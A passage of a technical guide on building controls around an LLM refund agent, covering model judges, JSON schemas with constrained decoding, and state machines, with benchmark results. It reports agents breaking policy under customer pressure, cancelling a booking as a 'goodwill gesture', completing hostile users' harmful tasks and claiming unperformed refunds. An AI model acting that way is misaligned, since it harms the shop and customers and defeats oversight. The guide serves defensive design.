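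The shop can limit its approval requests in the same way. Suppose 4% of 1,000 refunds exceed $200 and each review takes two minutes. Sending only those refunds to the supervisor creates 40 requests and 80 minutes of work, compared with 1,000 requests and more than 33 hours if every refund needs approval. The longer queue would probably also make each approval less reliable. To check whether the supervisor still reads the requests, the shop can use Anthropic's method of occasionally adding a fake request that should obviously be rejected.

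### Using a judge where code could decide

Some rules that companies give to judges are simple comparisons. Google Cloud's example of a good rule limits account credits to $50 per interaction, which a programmer could check in a few lines of code.

The main argument for using a judge anyway is that someone on the legal team can write the rule in English and change it without waiting for a programmer. A judge may also catch problems that nobody thought to write a check for. One given the full written policy might have caught some of the retail violations that Yu and colleagues' coded rules missed.

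The argument against using a model judge for a rule that code can check is that the judge adds avoidable errors. If it missed 17% of the 40 refunds above $200, about seven would go out without approval, whereas code that correctly compared each amount with $200 would miss none. A judge can also get checkable facts wrong, as the model that reviewed writes for Yu and colleagues did. A customer can also try to talk a judge into approving a refund, which wouldn't work on a numeric comparison.

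The shop can get most of the benefit by letting the judge add objections but never remove them. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, recommends letting a mechanical check overrule a judge's approval, but never letting a judge overrule a mechanical rejection. His evidence comes from systems that rewrite prompts automatically, not from live agent actions. In those systems, judges were too lenient towards work that looked tidy, and rewriting their instructions soon stopped helping. Anthropic likewise failed to fix its judge's mistakes about consent by changing the prompt.

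A plain-English rule can be a stopgap while someone writes the code. Once the code works, the shop should remove the rule from the judge, unless the judge catches something the code misses.

### Dividing the actions

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) applies a similar order to whole systems. Fixed rules come first and handle most actions, followed by classifiers and then a language model with a limited budget. The system blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks with no false blocks, but Fokou wrote both the system and the test.

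The shop can use a simpler rule. Code decides everything it can compute from records the agent can't change, and its refusals are final. A model judge decides the remaining questions that depend on the meaning of a text, if the shop can tolerate an occasional mistake. A person decides when a mistake would be too serious or when the judge is unsure.

| Action | Code | Judge | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
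| Refund up to $200 | Identity, date, amount, earlier refunds | Not needed if the customer confirms the item with a button | After three refusals |
| Refund above $200 | The same | Not needed | Every time |
| Email | Recipient's address | Excessive promises | When the judge is unsure |
| Closing a ticket | Ticket belongs to this customer | Whether the complaint is resolved | When the judge is unsure |

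The confirmation button is better than a judge for ordinary refunds because the customer knows whether she meant the kettle or the toaster. Code should run first in every row, so that neither the judge nor the supervisor spends time on a call that can't go ahead. If the judge can't decide on 2% of 1,000 emails (another invented figure), the staff get 20 requests on top of the 40 large refunds. If the requests from the judge climb into the hundreds, the shop should first write clearer rules for it.

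## Replacing free-text output with a schema

In the invented baseline, the code that searches the refund agent's closing sentence for an outcome and an amount misread 8 of 1,000 runs.

Programmers call such code a parser. Suppose the shop's parser looks for the word "refunded" and takes the last dollar amount in the sentence. It reads "Refunded $80 for the cracked kettle, customer informed" correctly, but other sentences defeat it:

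| Closing sentence | What happened | What the parser records |
|---|---|---|
| "Refunded $80, not the $120 she asked for." | Refund of $80 | Refund of $120 |
| "Not refunded, because the $80 kettle arrived 41 days ago." | No refund | Refund of $80 |

A programmer could add a rule for each of these, but the model can always word the sentence differently. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) report the same problem from their own applications. Models differ in the format they usually produce, so switching models can break a parser that used to work.

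With an output schema, the code no longer has to search a sentence at all.

### The refund agent's schema

Most schemas for language models describe JSON, a common text format for labelled data. For the kettle, the agent's closing message would be:

```
{"result": {"outcome": "refunded", "order_number": "K-204817", "amount_cents": 8000}}
```

The schema is itself written in JSON, in a standard language called JSON Schema. This part describes a completed refund:

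```
1  {"type": "object",
2   "properties": {
3     "outcome":      {"type": "string", "enum": ["refunded"]},
4     "order_number": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^K-[0-9]{6}$"},
5     "amount_cents": {"type": "integer"}
6   },
7   "required": ["outcome", "order_number", "amount_cents"],
8   "additionalProperties": false}
```

On line 3, "enum" lists the permitted values, here only one. The pattern on line 4 accepts "K-" followed by exactly six digits. Line 5 rules out "$80.00" and "eighty dollars". Line 7 makes all three fields required, and line 8 forbids any others.

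The other outcomes need different fields, so each gets its own form:

| Outcome | Other fields |
|---|---|
| `refunded` | Order number, amount in cents |
| `declined` | Order number, reason from a fixed list |
| `sent_for_review` | Order number, amount in cents |
| `cannot_decide` | A short text on what is missing |

With separate forms, a response that combines "declined" with an amount of 8000 doesn't match the schema. If the shop used one form with every field, the agent could return that combination, and the code couldn't determine which value was correct. The full schema is an object with one field, `result`, which must match one of the four forms.

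The last outcome, `cannot_decide`, covers customers who never give an order number or whose case fits none of the other forms. Without it, the agent would have to make up an order number, and the pattern would make that number look real. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* warns that a model always tries to fit the schema, which can lead it to invent values when the input is unrelated to the requested fields. Cases marked `cannot_decide` go to an employee. If there are many, the schema is probably missing an outcome.

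### Validating and retrying

The simplest way to enforce the schema is to check the finished message and ask again if it doesn't match:

```
1  for attempt in 1, 2, 3:
2      output = model(prompt)
3      errors = compare(output, schema)
4      if errors is empty: return output
5      prompt = prompt + output + "This does not match the schema: " + errors
6  send the case to an employee
```

The error message should name the field and the problem, for example "amount_cents must be an integer, not $80.00". Tam and colleagues had Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, reformat the outputs that didn't parse, and scores for JSON output improved.

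This loop must repeat only the closing message, with the tools switched off, because by then the agent has already paid the refund and emailed the customer. If the harness restarted the whole run, the refund service would block a second payment, but the customer might get a second email.

Validating the output and retrying when it fails works with any model and can enforce every rule that JSON Schema can express. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study* calls this approach expensive, slow and unreliable, because each retry is another model call and none is guaranteed to succeed. The case study gives the view of .txt, a company that sells the alternative. The cost depends on how often the model gets the format wrong. If 20 (an invented figure) of the shop's 1,000 closing messages each needed one retry, that would add 20 short calls to the several thousand already made.

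### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing an invalid message in the first place. A model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, give the general algorithm, which in simplified form is:

```
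1  output = ""
2  repeat:
3      allowed = every token the grammar permits after output
4      p = the model's probability for each token, given prompt + output
5      set p to 0 for every token outside allowed
6      next = pick a token in proportion to p
7      if next is the end marker: return output
8      output = output + next
```

The grammar on line 3 is a set of rules, built from the schema, that specify which text can come next. After line 5, each allowed token *t* has probability *p*(*t*) divided by the total probability of all allowed tokens.

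Suppose the agent has written everything up to the opening quotation mark of the outcome, and only four tokens have any noticeable probability (invented figures, and real models may split these words into several tokens):

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| approved | 50% | No | 0% |
| refunded | 30% | Yes | 75% |
| declined | 10% | Yes | 25% |
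| The | 10% | No | 0% |

The software removes "approved" and "The" and rescales the remaining 40% of the probability to 100%. If it then picks "declined", the grammar no longer permits an amount, because the form for that outcome has no amount field.

The table also shows a weakness of masking. Perhaps "approved" was the most likely word because a supervisor had agreed to the refund but the shop hadn't paid it yet. Masking would then probably turn an invalid answer into a valid but false one. The shop can reduce this risk by explaining the four outcomes in the prompt, so that a permitted word is the most likely one even before masking.

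Masking doesn't have to slow the model down. On schemas for function calls, Geng and colleagues measured a median of 15.4 milliseconds per token without constraints and 6.4 with Guidance, an open-source program for constrained decoding. Guidance skips the model whenever the grammar leaves only one way to continue, as with field names. Two other programs, Llamacpp and Outlines, took about 30 milliseconds per token, and Outlines also needed more than three seconds to prepare each schema.

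### What OpenAI and Anthropic guarantee

A team that uses a commercial model doesn't have to build constrained decoding itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a strict mode that applies it to a schema the developer supplies. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the first request with a new schema takes longer, and the company then keeps the grammar prepared from that schema for 24 hours after its last use.

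Both companies support only part of JSON Schema:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum of a number | Yes, except on fine-tuned models | No |
| Text patterns | Yes, except on fine-tuned models | Simple ones |
| Limits on a list's length | Yes, except on fine-tuned models | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
| Optional fields | No, but a field can allow an empty value | Up to 24 per request |
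| Order of fields | As in the schema | Compulsory fields first, then optional ones |
| Values from a fixed list | Exact | Capital letters may differ |

The refund schema uses only features that both support. OpenAI doesn't allow a choice between forms at the top level of a schema, so the four forms sit inside `result`. The outcomes are in lower case, and the shop's code should ignore case when it compares them.

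The schema sets no minimum for the amount because Anthropic's service would reject a schema that included one. Some of Anthropic's libraries remove the unsupported rule, add it to the field's description, and check the response against the original schema. But at least one of its TypeScript helpers removes the rule without checking the response, so a developer who wrote "minimum: 1" could receive an amount of 0 without any warning. It's safer to check the minimum in the shop's own code.

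OpenAI and Anthropic both list cases where a response can break the schema, although OpenAI advertises that developers don't need to validate or retry badly formatted responses and Anthropic calls the output "always valid". If the model declines to answer for safety reasons, its response may not match the schema. If it reaches its length limit, the JSON may stop halfway. Anthropic returns the usual success code for a refusal, so a program that checks only for errors would miss it. The shop's code should therefore check why the model stopped before it reads any field, and treat anything other than a normal ending as an unknown outcome.

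A schema for the closing message doesn't constrain the agent's tool calls, which need their own strict setting. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that expects a number of passengers. Without the setting, the model might write "two" or put the 2 in quotation marks, but with it the tool always receives the number 2. If the shop turns this on for its refund tool and changes the argument to whole cents, the refund service will have much less cleaning to do. The service should still keep its cleaning code, because the nightly script calls it too.

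### How many real schemas the tools support

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas and tested how often constrained decoding produced matching output. They ran each schema once, with a 40-second limit for preparing the grammar and another 40 seconds for writing the output. Some of their results were:

| Schemas | Model alone: output matched | With Guidance: output matched | OpenAI: schema accepted | OpenAI: output matched, if accepted |
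|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 89% | 100% |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65% | 86% | 30% | 97% |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38% | 69% | 13% | 92% |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13% | 41% | 9% | 100% |

The first two columns come from a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters, so a current model would probably do far better on its own. They aren't directly comparable with the OpenAI columns, which come from a different model. OpenAI rejected most of the larger schemas but almost always produced matching output for those it accepted. These figures date from January 2025, and OpenAI may support more of JSON Schema now. The refund schema is small and simple, so it most resembles the function calls.

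It is worse for a program to accept a schema and enforce only part of it than to reject it outright, which is inconvenient but safe. Geng and colleagues also ran four open-source programs on the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 features. XGrammar let through invalid output at least once for 38 of those features, and Guidance for only one. A team that runs its own model should therefore validate the output even when constrained decoding is on.

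### Valid output with wrong values

An output can match a schema that requires an integer and still contain the wrong integer. If an agent issuing an $80 refund writes 80 in the field for cents, the message matches the schema and the shop records a refund of 80 cents. Geng and colleagues describe a hypothetical case where masking itself causes such an error. The model is about to write 89,000, but the grammar forbids the comma, so the model writes another zero instead and ends up with 890000.

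Wrong values are much more common than broken formats. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models can extract the right values from text, images and audio. Nearly all of the models produced valid JSON, but the best value accuracy was 83.0% on text, 67.2% on images and 23.7% on audio. *LLMStructBench* (2026) scores valid format and correct extraction separately, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. The refund agent's error rate should be lower because its task is easier: it only has to copy an order number and an amount from its own recent tool calls. An agent working from phone recordings might well come close to the audio result.

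For refunds, the shop can catch these mistakes by comparing the closing message with the refund service's record of the payment. The order update should use the service's amount, and any mismatch should go to an employee, because the agent may also have told the customer the wrong figure. The shop still needs the closing message because if the agent never called the refund service, the service has no record of why the customer got no refund.

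Even a message with correct values can describe a refund the shop forbids. Take this request to the refund tool:

```
{"order_number": "K-204817", "amount_cents": 8000}
```

The refund request has both fields, the order number fits the pattern, the order exists, and the customer paid exactly $80 for her kettle. The shop should pay if the kettle arrived 12 days ago, but a refund would break the 30-day rule if it arrived 41 days ago. The request is identical in both cases, so no schema can separate them, and the validator still has to look up the delivery date.

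### Whether a fixed format harms reasoning

Some developers avoid schemas because they worry that a model reasons worse when it has to write JSON. Most of this worry comes from a 2024 study by Tam and colleagues, which tested five models. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, adding a schema to a prompt that already asked for JSON reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 74.7% to 49.3% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 87.0% to 23.4%, but barely affected Gemini 1.5 Flash.

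Some of these losses had little to do with reasoning. Tam and colleagues report that 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers on this task failed to parse, which may explain most of its drop. On another task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in OpenAI's older JSON mode always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered before reasoning. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a fixed list, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better. The refund agent's closing message is closer to a classification task than to a maths problem.

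Kurt's rebuttal for .txt, *Say What You Mean*, blamed the decline on inadequate prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas. The company sells structured generation, so it had a commercial interest in the answer, but an independent re-test, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, also found major flaws in the original study. The re-test called the rebuttal "very compelling" but still concluded that a fixed format can sometimes hurt performance.

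Geng and colleagues then repeated three of the reasoning tasks with Kurt's prompts. All four open-source programs matched or beat the unconstrained model on every task, by up to about 4 percentage points. Guidance did best, but the Guidance project hosts the benchmark, so its lead deserves some caution, though the general result holds without it.

Two papers from 2026 explain much of the disagreement. *The Format Tax* tests the effect of asking for JSON separately from the effect of masking tokens. Most open-weight models lost accuracy when the prompt asked for a structured format, with or without masking, while recent closed models lost almost nothing. *Constrained Decoding* compared constrained and unconstrained models on the same prompt and output format, and the constrained models consistently did better. It also found that reasoning inside JSON can still do worse than reasoning in ordinary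 prose.

The size of the loss depends on the model and the task. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) compared JSON instructions with equally detailed prose instructions for Haiku, Anthropic's small model. These are some of the main results, from tests that aren't comparable with one another:

| Test | Model | Baseline | With the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues, school maths | GPT-4o mini, strict mode | 94.6% | 91.7% |
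| Geng and colleagues, school maths | Llama 3.1 8B, masking | 80.1% | 81.6–83.8% |
| *Capacity, Not Format* | Haiku | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| *Capacity, Not Format* | Sonnet 4.6 | About 89% | About 89% |
| *Capacity, Not Format*, competition maths | Opus 4.7 | 96.2% | 91.0% |

None of Haiku's answers failed to parse, so broken JSON can't explain its 28-point loss. Opus 4.7's result shows that a strong model can also lose accuracy on problems near the limit of its ability. So masking seems mostly harmless, but making a model solve a hard problem inside JSON can lower its accuracy, particularly if the model is small.

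### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

The remedy is to let the model reason in ordinary text and use the schema only for the result. *The Format Tax* found that this recovers most of the lost accuracy.

The agent can make two calls, one that answers freely and one that converts the answer to JSON. Tam and colleagues found that this performed almost the same as free text for most models, though the conversion occasionally introduced errors with Llama 3 8B. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose doing both in a single call. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and constrained decoding then begins.

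Many current models already have a separate reasoning phase. Anthropic calls this thinking, and its models do it before they write the response. The grammar doesn't apply to the thinking, so the model can reason freely and still return valid JSON. But thinking counts towards the length limit, so a low limit can cut off the JSON.

Another common method is to put a "reasoning" field before the answer in the schema. OpenAI's models generate fields in schema order, so the reasoning comes first. With Anthropic's models, the developer has to mark every field as required to keep that order. But Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that a reasoning field can cause the company's newer models to decline the whole request, and Anthropic still charges for the request. The document recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

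The refund agent makes its difficult decisions when it chooses which tools to call. Its closing message only has to report what happened, so requiring a schema there should reduce its quality little, if at all. If the shop uses a small model, it should also compare results with and without the strict setting on the refund tool, because the model has to decide the refund amount in that call.

### Replacing the parser

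The shop shouldn't switch from the parser to the schema overnight, since other code may depend on the old sentence. It can run both side by side:

1. Give a model the 1,000 recorded traces and have it fill in the schema for each. This changes nothing in the live agent, and it may reveal a missing outcome, such as a customer who withdrew her complaint.
2. Add the schema to the live agent, with an extra `summary` field at the start that contains the old closing sentence. The parser reads this field and still updates the orders. The code only logs the values from the other fields.
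3. Compare both readings with the refund service's record and, where there was no refund, with the conversation.
4. Update the orders from the new fields, and keep the parser running in the background for a few weeks.
5. Delete the parser, the `summary` field, and any line in the prompt about how to word the closing sentence.

Suppose the comparison in step 3 covers another 1,000 runs, with these invented results:

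| Runs | Parser | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| 991 | Right | Right |
| 7 | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | Wrong | Wrong |

The schema cuts misread runs from eight to two. The shop also needs the payment record, as the last row shows. If both readings contain the same wrong amount, comparing them only with each other would count that run as correct.

The new schema could also change how the agent words its summary, which might make the parser look better or worse than it was. The shop can check this by comparing the parser's eight errors here with the eight it made in the original traces.

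After the switch, the schema and the code that reads the model's output have to change together. OpenAI recommends generating the schema from the data types in the program, so that a programmer who edits one can't forget the other. When the shop adds an outcome, it should update the code that reads the message before it updates the schema it sends to the model. Otherwise, the agent could return an outcome that the code doesn't recognize yet.

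## Turning the order of steps into an explicit state machine

The schema records how a run ended, but the order of the steps before that still depends mostly on one sentence in the prompt, "verify identity first". The refund service enforces that order only for refunds. The agent can still look up a customer's purchase before verifying their identity, or close a ticket while a supervisor is deciding on the refund.

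A state machine can cover all five tools. A transition is a permitted move between states, and it can have a guard, a condition that must be true before the case moves. The harness keeps the current state in the shop's database and reads it before every tool call.

### The refund agent's machine

Most of the states come from the prompt. The identity rule separates received cases from verified ones. The 30-day limit and "refund once" determine whether an order is eligible, and the supervisor rule adds a waiting state. "Be polite" applies in every state, so it doesn't add one. The traces show cases the prompt leaves out, such as customers who withdraw a complaint and problems the agent can't settle.

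| State | Meaning | Tools the agent may call |
|---|---|---|
| Received | A customer has written, but the shop hasn't confirmed who she is | Verify, close |
| Verified | The shop has confirmed her identity | Look up, email, close |
| Eligible | One particular order qualifies for a refund | Look up, refund, email, close |
| Awaiting approval | A supervisor is deciding | Look up, email |
| Refunded | The payment company has confirmed the refund | Look up, email, close |
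| Escalated | An employee has taken over | None |
| Closed | The case is over | None |

The transitions are:

| From | To | Guard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | Verified | Her details match one customer | Verification record |
| Verified | Eligible | Her order arrived within 30 days and has no earlier refund or rejected request | Refund service's verdict on the order |
| Eligible | Verified | The agent looks up another order, which doesn't qualify | Refund service's verdict on that order |
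| Eligible | Refunded | The validator allows the refund | Payment reference |
| Eligible | Awaiting approval | The validator returns "review" | Saved request |
| Awaiting approval | Refunded | The supervisor approves and the second check passes | Approval and payment reference |
| Awaiting approval | Verified | The supervisor rejects the request | Rejection |
| Received, verified, eligible or refunded | Closed | No payment has an unknown outcome | Helpdesk record |
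| Any state except closed | Escalated | None | None |

The refund case for the cracked kettle that arrived 12 days ago passes through the states `received`, `verified`, `eligible`, `refunded` and `closed`. If the kettle had arrived 41 days ago, the case would stay in `verified`, where the agent can't call the refund tool.

The database stores the order number with the state because "eligible" applies to only one order. Otherwise, the agent could look up the kettle's order and then refund the toaster's. If the customer wants both refunded, the harness opens a second case, which starts in the "verified" state.

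The validator still has to check every refund because the state only records an earlier check, and an order that qualified on day 30 no longer qualifies on day 31. The state machine also doesn't check the refund amount.

### Why only receipts advance the state

A receipt is evidence from a tool or database that a step took place. The model's text doesn't count as a receipt. Suppose the payment service times out and the model writes that it has refunded the $80. If the harness moved the case to the refunded state because of that sentence, the customer might never get her money, and the state machine would block her next request. A customer could also exploit this weakness by writing that she has already passed verification.

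*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) uses the same principle in an experiment on agents that manage projects. A step counts as done only when the agent produces a receipt with the number of the current request. The agent can't complete a step by claiming in prose that it is done or by repeating an old receipt.

For the shop, the code could look like this:

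```
1  function advance(case, receipt):
2      if the database already contains this receipt: return
3      for move in transitions[case.version]:
4          if move fits case.state and receipt.type, and its guard is true:
5              save the receipt and the new state in one transaction
6              return
7      escalate the case
```

Line 7 handles receipts that fit no transition. For example, a payment reference for a case still in the verified state means money has gone out by a route the machine doesn't cover, so an employee should look into it.

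If a payment times out, no receipt arrives, so the case stays in the `eligible` state. If the outcome is still unknown after the refund service resends the request, the harness escalates the case.

### Drafting the machine from traces

In August 2026, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, described a program that builds a state machine from recorded runs in milliseconds. It works in three steps:

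1. Reduce each trace to a sequence of activities, such as tool names, and arrange the sequences in a tree, so that runs with the same beginning share a branch.
2. Merge all points in the tree that follow the same activity. If an agent searches, edits and searches again, the two points after a search become one state, and the path becomes a loop.
3. Drop any transition that occurs only once in all the traces, unless it is the only way out of its state.

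The result has one state per activity, plus a starting state. Across twelve public datasets, the machines had between 7 and 43 states and replayed new traces almost completely. On τ²-bench, a single machine built from four models' traces fully replayed the traces of each model. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the order of steps more than the model does. If so, the shop could keep its draft when it switches models.

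With only the five tools as activities, the refund agent's mined machine would have six states. Some of its transitions might be (invented figures):

| Transition in the traces | Runs | Should the shop keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Verify → look up | 880 | Yes |
| Start → look up | 60 | No, the agent reads an order before verifying the customer |
| Look up → refund | 650 | Only for a verified customer and an eligible order |
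| Refund → refund | 5 | No, the agent repeated a refund |
| Refund → close | 35 | Perhaps, but the customer got no email |

The program learns from both failed and successful runs, so the agent's mistakes become transitions in the state machine. This machine, if used unchanged, would permit the repeated refunds the shop wants to stop.

A state machine built from error-free traces can still permit errors, because "look up" is a single state whether or not the agent verified the customer first. Suppose the shop lets anyone ask about a delivery. Some correct runs go from the start to a lookup and then to an email, while others go from verification to a lookup and then to a refund. After merging, the machine also accepts a lookup followed by a refund with no verification, though no trace contains that sequence. A person therefore has to add states such as "verified".

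Rare but legitimate transitions may also be missing. If a transition occurs in 0.1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that it appears in none of 1,000 traces and another 37% chance that it appears in exactly one. Step 3 usually drops transitions that appear in only one trace.

A mined state machine is still useful for drafting, because it reveals sequences the shop might not have thought of. Cho and colleagues also use theirs to predict failures. On the dataset where this worked best, a failing run received a higher risk score than a successful one about 94% of the time.

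### Single ordering rules

The shop may not need seven states. Two rules would close the gaps described at the start: verify the customer before looking up an order, and don't close a ticket while a refund request is open. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a system for enforcing such rules. LeanGuard's rules can refer to earlier calls too. In simplified form, an Agent-C rule for the shop would be:

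```
before look_up(order):
    verify(customer) must have succeeded
    and customer must own order
```

Without the last line, a customer could verify her own identity and then open someone else's order. To check the rule, Agent-C takes the verification result from the tool's recorded output and the order's owner from the database.

A "before" rule applies only if the agent makes the later call. Agent-C also has a "sequence" rule, which requires both calls to happen. If the shop used a sequence rule for verification and refunds, every run would have to end in a refund.

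An "after" rule could require an email after each refund. The rule can't block the refund, because the email may still follow. Agent-C therefore allows a call if the run could still go on to satisfy every rule, and it lets a run end normally only once every rule is satisfied. It checks this with a solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can all be true together.

When a call breaks a rule, Agent-C has the model replace it. With open-weight models, Agent-C can regenerate only the faulty part, much as constrained decoding enforces a schema. Commercial services don't expose the probabilities this requires, so their models must generate a complete new call.

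Kamath and colleagues tested it on τ-bench. These are the results without and with Agent-C:

| Domain and model | Runs that kept the policy | Tasks solved within the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Retail, GPT-5 | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| Retail, Qwen3-32B | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
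| Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

As with LeanGuard's zero violations, the 100% follows from the design. Part of the gain in the second column comes from the scoring, because an unguarded agent got no credit for a task it solved while breaking a rule. Still, the rules don't seem to have stopped the agents from doing their work. The main drawback was time. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 without.

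Ordering rules and a full machine treat unlisted actions differently:

| | Ordering rules | State machine |
|---|---|---|
| Action nobody listed | Runs | The harness refuses it |
| Work before the first check | One rule | All states and transitions |
| Case that waits for days | The rule needs the history of earlier runs | The database holds the state |
| Typical mistake | A missing rule lets a wrong call through | A missing transition blocks a correct call |

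If the two gaps were the shop's only concern, two rules would be better. The state machine is worthwhile when cases pause for approval and continue in a later run, or when the shop wants to tell the model what to do next.

### From transcript to enforcement

Zhang and colleagues tested how strongly a state should influence the model by keeping the task, rules and model the same and changing only how the state reached the agent.

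The agent manages an invented purchasing project, with steps such as requesting quotes and choosing a vendor. Some steps can't start until others are finished. Over 44 messages, a scripted user asks for steps out of order, changes the plan midway, and sets traps, such as requesting a step too early or mentioning a finished step as if it were new. Once, the user explicitly tells the agent to repeat a finished step, and the agent should comply. An episode succeeds only if the agent carries out every step it should and none it shouldn't. Code grades each episode by checking the receipts, without using a model as a judge.

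The agent worked in four set-ups:

- **Transcript:** it has only the project plan and the conversation.
- **Checklist:** every message also includes an accurate list of each step's status.
- **Directives:** instead of the list, the message includes one instruction, such as not to repeat a finished step.
- **Enforcement:** the agent gets the same instruction, and a gate refuses any step that doesn't fit the state.

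For projects with ten steps, the success rates over 128 episodes each were:

| | Qwen3-235B without reasoning | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Directives | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Enforcement | 98% | 95% | 98% |

The larger model improved with each successive set-up when it did not reason before each reply. With reasoning, it did far better when given only the transcript, and the differences between neighbouring set-ups could all be due to chance. On 15-step projects with more prerequisites, enforcement scored slightly lower than directives (93% against 95%), a difference that could also be due to chance.

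The main score exaggerates some of the differences. The agent reports a completed step by writing a code, and this score counts the code even if the agent only cites it while refusing. With a more lenient score, the first column becomes 50%, 79%, 90% and 98%, and the gap between directives and enforcement is no longer significant.

The 98% also shows little about the model, because a script that tried to carry out every request would have scored 99% behind the same gate. As long as the machine's state is right, enforcement prevents wrong steps even if the model has lost track of the project.

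### Why an accurate checklist fails

In one episode, the agent obtained an insurance certificate, and the user mentioned the task again five messages later. The agent had the checklist and wrote that the step was "already marked DONE", but then booked it a second time.

Zhang and colleagues replayed such moments to find out why. In 42 of 52 repeated steps from the transcript set-up, Qwen3-235B's output never mentioned that the step had already been done. The model checked the prerequisites, found them complete and repeated the step. The refund agent could make the same mistake. If a customer asks again about her kettle, the identity, date and amount still look right, and the agent may not check whether the shop has already refunded her.

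The agent's own earlier messages influenced it more than the checklist did. When the researchers deleted its earlier reply with the receipt, it repeated the step in 79% of samples instead of 21%. A harness that shortens long conversations should therefore keep the receipts of completed actions.

The position of an instruction mattered too. Moving the directives from the user's message to the system prompt reduced Qwen3-235B's success rate from 84% to 39%. This may not hold for other models, but a team should test both positions rather than assume the system prompt works better.

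Directives also used no more tokens in total than the transcript, even counting the extra calls that matched each request to a step, because they made the agent's replies shorter. The checklist used 34% more tokens.

Part of the transcript's weakness came from an earlier version of the prompt, which didn't say that each step should happen only once. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning succeeded in 16 of 32 episodes without that instruction and in all 32 with it. The shop should write "refund once per order" in its prompt before it builds a state machine.

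### Two benchmarks with opposite results

On τ²-bench's airline tasks, a model converted the written policy into 16 rules, and the gate compared each write with those rules and the current database. This is closer to the shop's validator than to its state machine. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-235B 100 times in each set-up, always with the full policy in the prompt:

| | Tasks solved | Runs with a wrong write | Writes that broke a rule |
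|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 39% | 54% | 26 |
| State shown | 52% | 38% | 4 |
| Warning the agent can override | 49% | 44% | 8 |
| Gate | 54% | 35% | 0 |

The agent did clearly better with the gate than without one, but it solved only slightly more tasks than when it was shown the state instead, and that difference could be chance. The warnings failed when the simulated customer applied pressure. In one run, the agent cancelled a booking against the rules as a "goodwill gesture", because the customer claimed a colleague had promised it.

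For Qwen3.6-35B, the gate changed almost nothing (73.0% without it and 75.5% with it). This smaller model rarely attempted a forbidden write, so the rules would have blocked one in only 3.5% of its unguarded runs, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B. Most of its failures came from choosing the wrong flight or payment method in a permitted call, which these rules can't detect.

The shop can make the same estimate by replaying its machine over the 1,000 traces. In 12 runs of the invented baseline, the agent issued a refund before verification or repeated a refund, and the validator already stops both errors. Most of the machine's benefit would come from the 60 runs in which the agent looked up an order first.

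PM-Bench produced the opposite result. Its agent goes through a simulated week and must carry out intentions at the right moment, such as when a certain event appears in a short story. Whether it should act depends on the meaning of a text, so the gate relied on a language model's judgement. With Qwen3-235B, showing the list of intentions scored 0.77, while the two gates scored between 0.70 and 0.72. With Qwen3.6-35B, enforcing the model's judgement scored 0.55, below the plain transcript's 0.63. The gate blocked about 22 actions per run, and 17 of those actions were correct.

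This is only one simulated week, but the explanation is convincing. A guard should depend on records rather than interpretation, so the refund agent's machine doesn't require the customer's complaint to be resolved before a case can close, and the judge still decides whether it was resolved.

### Whether capable models need fixed states

A fixed set of states could limit a capable model's flexibility. A customer might ask about delivery, mention a broken kettle, withdraw the complaint and then change her mind. A good clerk would follow her without a chart, and a strong model might too. If so, any transition missing from the shop's state machine would block a conversation the model could have handled.

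Some of the evidence supports this view. Reasoning removed most of the advantage of enforcement for Qwen3-235B. DeepSeek V4 Pro obeyed all 358 directives not to act, so a gate would have had nothing to refuse there. But its perfect score with the clearer prompt comes from only 32 episodes, which is consistent with a true success rate as low as 89%. The experiment also included only cooperative users.

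Kamath and colleagues tested hostile users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a harmful task, such as trying to send a refund to the wrong account, in 5 of 17 retail attacks without Agent-C and in none with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 also broke the airline policy in about 30% of ordinary runs. Newer models may do better, but a shop can't assume that a model that tracks steps well will also resist a persuasive customer.

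The states limit only which tools the agent can call, not how it conducts the conversation. In the verified state, for example, it can look up orders, answer questions and send emails in any order. The shop should add a state only when the permitted tools change, not for stages of the conversation such as "greeting" or "gathering details".

A better model makes some parts of the state machine unnecessary sooner than others. If the model does just as well without directives, the shop can drop them. The shop should keep the refusals that protect money and personal data, since these interfere little when the agent makes no mistakes.

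### How enforcement fails

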